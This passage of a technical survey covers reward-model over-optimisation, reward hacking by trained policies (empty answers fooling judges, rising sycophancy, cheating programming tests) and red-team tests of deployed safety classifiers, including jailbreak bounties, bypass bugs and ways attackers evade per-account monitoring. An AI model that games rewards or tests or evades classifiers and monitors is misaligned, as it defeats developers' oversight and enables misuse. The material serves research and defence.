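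Even without a penalty for drifting from its starting point, a policy may not learn to exploit a judge's weakness if it never finds it. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their starting policy, and only 19 were of the empty or meaningless kinds that fool judges. When they trained this policy against a vulnerable judge without the penalty, it had not learned to exploit the judge after 300 steps. But when they first fine-tuned it on data in which 3% to 3.8% of the examples were such responses, it learned to exploit the judge in all six runs.

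Some adversarial responses are much closer to ordinary text. An empty response isn't fluent, but a policy can easily produce one. Li and colleagues trained small policies against their Qwen3 judge without showing them any of the strings found by the search. The policy collected at least 200 rewards for wrong answers in 5 of 10 runs on one set of maths problems and in 3 of 10 runs on another. Of the rewarded wrong answers, 88% were empty. These policies were smaller than Lyu and colleagues' and were trained for longer with a much higher learning rate, which may be why they found the weakness unaided. Adv-RM's unpunctuated responses are also readable English, so keeping a policy near natural language may not rule them out.

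The objection therefore applies to the gibberish but not to adversarial inputs in general. It also means that the penalty and the starting policy are protecting the reward model. Neither helps when the reward model scores text from outsiders, who can submit anything.

### Facing a new attacker

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of retraining, when their attack no longer succeeded. They trained a new attacker in each round, but every attacker used the same method, and resisting one known method is only a basic check of robustness.

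Adv-RM in particular could stop finding weaknesses while some remain. It cannot find a bad response that both reward models overrate, because it depends on their disagreement. Its attacker also starts from fluent text, so it mostly cannot find gibberish. The longer policy training is some independent evidence of robustness, since an ordinary policy searches without using the second reward model. Running the gibberish attack on the twice-retrained model would be a stronger test. Zhang and colleagues propose adding their gibberish to adversarial training.

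Repeating the same attack on a retrained judge can be misleading. Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on a balanced mix of the strings they had found, then ran their search on it again. None of the 50 new candidates fooled it. But when they ran new searches on two other models and tried the resulting 3,954 strings on the retrained judge, its false-positive rate was 12.3%.

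## Reward models under optimisation

A policy in training can exploit a reward model's errors without aiming to deceive anyone, because training favours high scores whether or not they are deserved. If the score is V + X, where V is the response's true quality and X is the reward model's error, selecting for high scores selects for high values of both V and X.

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 64 responses then has an average score of about 3.3, and half of that is error. More generally, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show, the expected quality of a response with score s is

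s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Under this formula the score exaggerates quality, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Over-optimisation, which means raising the score beyond the point where true quality begins to fall, can happen only if the errors follow some other pattern. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses that differ from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

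### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They define d as the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies and found that the gain in quality, R, roughly follows

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

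| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain back to zero | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio between the new and old policies is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, which gives

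KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so d is about 1.8. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 responses. Increasing d much further requires a huge number of samples, since even n = 60,000 gives a d of only 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

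Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and some of the changes to the model affect neither the reward model's score nor the quality of the output. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows much less optimisation with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. The two methods look more alike when quality is plotted against the reward model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The formula relating quality to divergence for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

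Larger reward models had lower values of β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Policy size mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

The reinforcement-learning curve also suggests why developers collect new preferences and retrain the reward model during training. If they divide a distance d into k equal rounds, and each round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gain is

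d(α − β log d + β log k).

At the single-round peak, the gain is βd. Covering the same total distance in four rounds would add 1.39βd, more than doubling the gain. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

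### The gold reward model

Collecting enough human judgements to plot these curves would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, as the reference. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

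This method measures how far a reward model departs from its source of labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. If the gold model overrates confident mistakes, a policy that learns to make them will appear to improve. The gold model and the smaller models shared an architecture, so they may share errors that the comparison cannot detect. The gold model's labels were also more consistent than human labels. The curves are good evidence that over-optimisation happens and has a regular shape, but a developer cannot use them to choose a safe stopping point for a different reward model.

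The amount of preference data affects the stopping point too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest quality that optimisation could reach. In their mathematical model, the gain from a policy with divergence K is at most

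σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Nobody knows p in practice, so the formula indicates how the divergence should grow with the data but not what it should be. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many samples.

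The measured peaks closely fitted a straight line in √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, but for the smallest reward model a line in log M fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so they did not separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They tested best-of-n sampling and a calculated approximation to reinforcement learning, but did not train any policies.

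### When a KL penalty protects

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same quality, although the penalised policies scored higher on the reward model used in training. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Whether a penalty can prevent the worst outcomes depends partly on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error X is heavy-tailed if

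e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

A reward model's errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. If the model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The policy gives ordinary responses almost all the time and, very rarely, one that the reward model enormously overrates.

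Suppose a policy makes scores above some threshold t occur with probability 10/t. This adds roughly 10 points or more to the average score, whatever the threshold. The table compares the divergence required when scores above t originally had probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail, and when scores followed a standard normal distribution:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the normal tail |
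|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 5,000,000 |

If the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty for diverging from the initial policy shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change average quality. The policy then gets a huge score but is no better than when training began, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

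They also prove that the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed, provided that error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The independence condition may not hold in practice, since real reward models' errors often depend on features that correlate with quality.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the result for one model on random text was ambiguous. They then used a gradient-guided search to find extreme scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring response from this search 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. Later searches found gibberish with much higher scores, but such text is extremely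 improbable under an ordinary starting policy. Extreme errors therefore seem less dangerous for these models than common, moderate ones. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail.

### Biases that accompany good answers

A KL penalty does little against a bias towards a feature that is already common in the starting policy's responses. If a fifth of those responses to every prompt have the feature, a policy that gives only responses with it can have a divergence from the starting policy of log 5, or 1.6 nats, which is less than that of best-of-16 sampling.

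In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested how training amplifies such a feature. They trained a language model so that, for prompts containing a common phrase, its better responses tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.1%, only the rejected response did. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

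When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, because a preference label records which response won but not why. Reinforcement learning raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to almost 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%.

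The share of responses mentioning the word also rose when Hahm and colleagues used independent reward models with no bias towards it, because choosing better responses meant choosing those that mentioned it. When they removed the link between the word and quality, the bias did not grow. They had deliberately made this link unusually strong, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism without showing how common it is.

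### Replacing one bias with another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting a known bias from the reward may shift the policy towards a different bias. The bias subtracted is usually length, because reward models often overrate long answers.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They used three values of λ and trained four policies with each. The table compares the averages without a penalty and with the strongest one:

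| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which shows that the penalty caused the damage.

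Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence, since expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The length penalty may also have caused some of the damage directly, by leaving the policy less room to qualify or work out an answer. In either case, the developers would have replaced one fault with a worse one. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

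Other corrections have had similar problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not relieve over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length. The average correlation across a whole set of responses fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four of the strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original.

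### What an audit set can miss

An audit set is a fixed collection of responses on which developers test a reward model. Imagine that a reward model used to prefer long answers and that developers have tried two ways of correcting it. Someone asks when a bridge opened, and the right answer is 1932. Here are four possible answers and the scores from the two corrected models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
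|---|---|---|
| A: "Probably 1932." | 4 | 4 |
| B: "The bridge, which people still use today, opened in 1932." | 3 | 3 |
| C: "The bridge, which people still use today, opened in 1923." | 1 | 1 |
| D: "Definitely 1923." | 2 | 5 |

If the audit set contains the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C, both models rank every pair correctly and give identical scores. Both also score the short correct answer above the long one. But if a policy produces all four answers and the system keeps the best, Model 1 selects A and Model 2 selects D. Model 2 has lost its bias towards length but gained one towards confidence, which causes harm only if the policy produces answers like D.

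Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. They vary only the starting policy and hold fixed the audit set, the original and corrected reward models, the true measure of quality and the strength of the KL penalty. Every score calculated from the audit set, including accuracy, win rate and correlation with true quality, therefore stays the same. Yet the correction can remove the bias with one starting policy and move it elsewhere with another. The proof requires the audit responses to be distributed differently from those of the starting policies, which is normal for a public benchmark.

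The proof uses three normally distributed features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward model adds all three together, and the correction removes length. In the audit set the features are uncorrelated, so the correction appears to remove length and affect nothing else. In a policy's own responses, however, length may be correlated with the other two. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then gives these changes, compared with training on the uncorrected reward:

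- average confidence changes by −Cov(length, confidence)/β
- average quality changes by −Cov(length, quality)/β

The covariances are those of the starting policy. Four starting policies produce four different outcomes:

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Bias cured |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Quality improves but confidence shifts |
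| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The theorem counts any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution, including a decrease such as the fall in confidence in the third row. The result would also hold if confidence rose, as it would with a covariance of −0.5 in that row. Quality would still fall, and the audit results would be the same.

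The theorem leaves open what developers could learn from an audit set if they knew the starting policy. If the audit responses come from that policy and developers know the strength of the penalty, they can estimate what training will do by giving high-scoring responses more weight. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy far from where it started, because the audit set then contains few responses like those the trained policy produces.

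A second theorem gives measurements that are sufficient to distinguish all four outcomes. Developers optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare the two policies' responses for true quality and for every other irrelevant feature of interest. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n sampling or a short training run, trying at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correctness.

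These measurements still depend on a reliable reference judgement of quality, which developers often lack. They also cover only the features on the list, and comparing averages can miss changes that cancel out. Few developers do even this much. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that the bias had gone without another replacing it. Twelve reported better quality after optimisation but did not measure the other features needed.

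### Automated searches for exploitable preferences

Developers can correct only the biases they know about, so several recent methods search for unknown ones automatically. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models, a Hacker and an Auditor, against a fixed reward model. The Hacker learns to write high-scoring responses that the Auditor will not detect. The Auditor is a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability A that a response deserves its score.

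The Auditor is trained on examples of exploits, but a high-scoring response from the Hacker may simply be good. To identify exploits, the method measures how internal activity differs between the rejected and preferred responses in a human-labelled pair. It labels the Hacker's response an exploit if that response scores above the preferred one but its internal activity differs from the rejected response's in another direction. This sign is indirect, and an unusual but excellent response could show it too.

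The researchers then train an ordinary policy with the reward

R(x, y) · A^γ,

where γ controls how severely the Auditor's suspicion reduces the reward. With γ = 1, a response that scores 4 and has a 10% chance of being genuine receives 0.4. But a response that scores −4 receives −0.4, so suspicion increases its reward. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so developers using this formula have to choose it carefully.

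In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophancy from 34% to 68%. The rate was 54% with a KL penalty, 48% with Adv-RM's retrained reward model, and 36% with the Auditor. The Auditor reduced helpfulness only from 79.2 to 78.6, whereas the KL penalty reduced it to 70.1. In a separate experiment, the share of programming answers that exploited the tests instead of solving the problem fell from 57% to 18%.

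Beigi and colleagues measured these effects on trained policies, so the audit-set theorem does not undermine their results. But their main comparison measured only usefulness and one targeted bias in each setting. The sycophancy test, for example, did not measure whether the answers had become longer or more confident. The results are therefore evidence of less sycophancy without much loss of usefulness, but they do not rule out a new bias. Beigi and colleagues also found that exploits can spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests became more sycophantic too, which is a good reason to measure more than the targeted bias.

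Other methods try to describe a reward model's preferences in words. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read two responses and propose features that might explain their scores, such as friendlier wording. Another model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls, and the first model is then trained on the explanations that passed. This training improved its success rate, but at best only 48% of its explanations passed both checks.

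He and colleagues used 50 response pairs to identify six potential biases in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. These included padding, polished language, repeating the user's details and assertive wording. The model also tended to reward precise statements of uncertainty, so a developer who penalised only assertive wording might train a policy that adds invented error margins to its answers.

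To correct the biases, He and colleagues added each one to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. On a benchmark of reward-model exploits, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. However, the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so training on the discovered biases accounted for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point improvement.

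These accuracy figures all come from fixed benchmarks, the kind of evidence the theorem applies to. They show that the corrected model ranks the benchmark examples better, but they cannot show whether a policy would find a different bias. Comparing the original and corrected reward models using best-of-n sampling would be an easy next test. Testers could run RewardExplainer again on the winning responses to look for biases not on the original list.

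## Tests of deployed safety classifiers

A classifier is rarely the only defence against misuse of a commercial language model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers screen its inputs and outputs, and the operator can limit the number of messages a user sends or close the account. A 2025 safeguards report by Anthropic lists real-time classifiers alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response to new attacks.

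A test of such a system covers one configuration at one time, because the operator can change a threshold or retrain a classifier without announcing it. Some changes are public. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon reportedly bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred non-citizens from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new system for detecting attempts to bypass its safeguards, so a test from early June would have covered a different system from the one released under the same name in July.

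The software that connects the components can also fail. In one bounty, a participant seemed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers completely, but the service had a bug that let it send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the bug.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has documented the tests of its Constitutional Classifiers unusually well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers designed them to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block, and a universal one works on the vast majority of questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions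 in a row.

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. It might permit explaining high-school chemistry but prohibit explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example questions and answers for each category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known attacks. The researchers then train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new data.

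The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's whole message before the model answered. The output classifier read only the answer, and after each token t it updated its estimate pₜ of the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. This let the service display text as the model wrote it. The service stopped the answer as soon as pₜ exceeded a threshold, so one mistaken estimate above the threshold was enough to cut off a harmless answer.

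Sharma and colleagues measured what each part of the defense contributed on a sample of prompts from their bounty. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's refusals alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### The 2025 bounty

For the bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants and gave them ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got answers to all ten. An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist of expected details, and each had to score at least half as much as an unguarded model's typical answer. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

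About 183 people actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own estimates. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none contained answers to more than five when the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

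The best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some contained very long answers that scored well because of their length, and Sharma and colleagues think many of these would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. The choice of questions also affected the results, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

The bounty tested a prototype that was too strict to sell. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

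### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants passed at least one question and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

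If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no complete success.

The attackers' task was easier than it would be in normal use. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone planning an attack would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

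### What the first version cost

Sharma and colleagues also built a cheaper, less strict version and tested it on chemical-weapons questions with automatically generated attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A version covering all the weapons in the bounty refused about 1.74% of traffic.

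The 4,720 hours and the 0.38% therefore come from different systems. The bounty showed that a very strict system could withstand a lot of human effort to break it. The second experiment showed that a practical system could stop a large set of automatic attacks, but not that it would withstand the bounty.

False alarms also vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more on chemistry questions, so a chemist would be refused more often than average.

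### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the earlier design again, in an implementation that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, each of which let them get answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

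The attacks often made the answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues found this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's accuracy.

The weakness arose partly because the output classifier was not given the user's question, and some answers look harmless without it. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the question and answer together. This was more robust but used 50% more compute.

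To reduce the cost they arranged classifiers in a cascade. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one, which decides whether to block them. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges goes to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂.

In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and about 10% of exchanges went to the second stage. The average per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂, and the first-stage classifier accounted for 77% of it. Any further saving had to come mainly from the first stage.

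The researchers therefore replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a linear classifier applied to the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges escalated, the average computation falls to about 0.055 times c₂, an eighth of the first cascade's.

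Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange at every token. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and weighted each position's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position scoring −4 then gets about 1/400 of the weight of one scoring +2. The penalty is therefore very small when the probe scores the shared paragraph as harmless, but large when it raises a confident false alarm.

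When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because the two make fairly different mistakes. The paper compares the four systems as follows:

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
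|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest improvement is its lower cost. It adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The same post reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

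The final system went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 queries. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding new methods and do not claim that the system is secure. They suggest training the guarded model itself to resist requests for disguised answers. They found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so the average refusal rate again understates how often the system refuses harmless questions from scientists.

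### How much do the hours show?

If successes occur at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). A test that finds none therefore puts a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/T on the rate. That limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours for the 4,720-hour bounty, and one per 580 hours for the 1,736 hours spent on the successor.

Testers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of the public demonstration. They found none in 1,736 hours of testing the successor, but at the demonstration's rate that would happen 63% of the time even if the successor were no better. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. At the earlier design's rate, testers should have found 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none is about 12%. The testers of the newer system also had sample questions,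 the grading checklists and larger rewards, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

Total hours are a crude measure because they include the time of many people who made no progress, while the four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design took 27 hours on average. The result also depends heavily on who takes part. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

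Some of the most productive testers have worked for governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their staff could use models without safeguards, read internal documents and see the classifiers' scores, which the public could not do. They found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and one led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards.

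UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Thousands of hours of human testing had produced only one full success against Constitutional Classifiers. The automated attack took months to develop, and Anthropic intends its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people. Even so, the human tests had given little warning of it, because they measured what a few hundred people could do by hand in a few weeks. Attackers may no longer need that skill once somebody has written a program.

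The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* that Anthropic's own new automated tester, Anvil, found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. In one bounty on a biosecurity classifier, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions.

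### Other developers and public contests

OpenAI also uses two stages. Its system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes a fast first classifier that decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to a second stage of screening that uses more compute. Such a topic filter does not have to recognise an attack, but it presumably sends most legitimate biology questions to the second stage.

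Comparisons between developers are rare because each usually tests its own system in its own way. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one with FAR.AI's tools:

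| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all fields; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The low figures are more informative than the high ones. FAR.AI combined known techniques automatically and did not adapt them to each defence, so a model that fails has a weakness that other companies already know how to fix. A model that passes has withstood only this set of techniques, and expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak is also looser than Anthropic's, which required answers to every question, so the costs cannot be converted into bounty hours.

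Public contests draw on many more people. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for several leading developers, relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the platform opened in September 2024, contestants could get past some models' safeguards within minutes and past the best-defended ones within about a day. Models have since become much more robust.

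Contestants in the new contest attack AI agents with prompt injection, so it tests whole systems more than safety classifiers. The most successful contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If nobody succeeds in this contest or any other bounty, the models may have improved or the best attackers may have stayed away.

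### Monitoring across many interactions

The tests so far mostly measure whether a single exchange can get past the safeguards. An operator can also look for patterns over many exchanges, as UK AISI recommends in response to its own attack. Its researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they write that repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

Counting flags per account can identify attackers even when a classifier misses most individual attacks. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages and 20% of an attacker's, so it misses four attacks in five. If the flags are independent and the operator reviews any account with at least eight flags in 100 messages, more than 99.9% of attackers would be reviewed, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary users.

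Real flags are not independent. A toxicologist might trigger the classifier every day for legitimate reasons, and an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts. Still, attackers can be flagged far more often than ordinary users. To exclude participants who were not really red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues counted only those who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a threshold a hundred times the final system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

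A monitor that reviews conversations after the response can also tolerate more false alarms, because a mistaken flag creates work for a reviewer but does not interrupt the user. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-alarm rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. A 1% rate would be 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 classifiers refuse. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

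The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it excludes misuse that both miss. Monitoring after the fact may also come too late, because the attacker already has the answer. Monitoring helps most against attacks that take many attempts to develop, and least against a known attack that needs only one.

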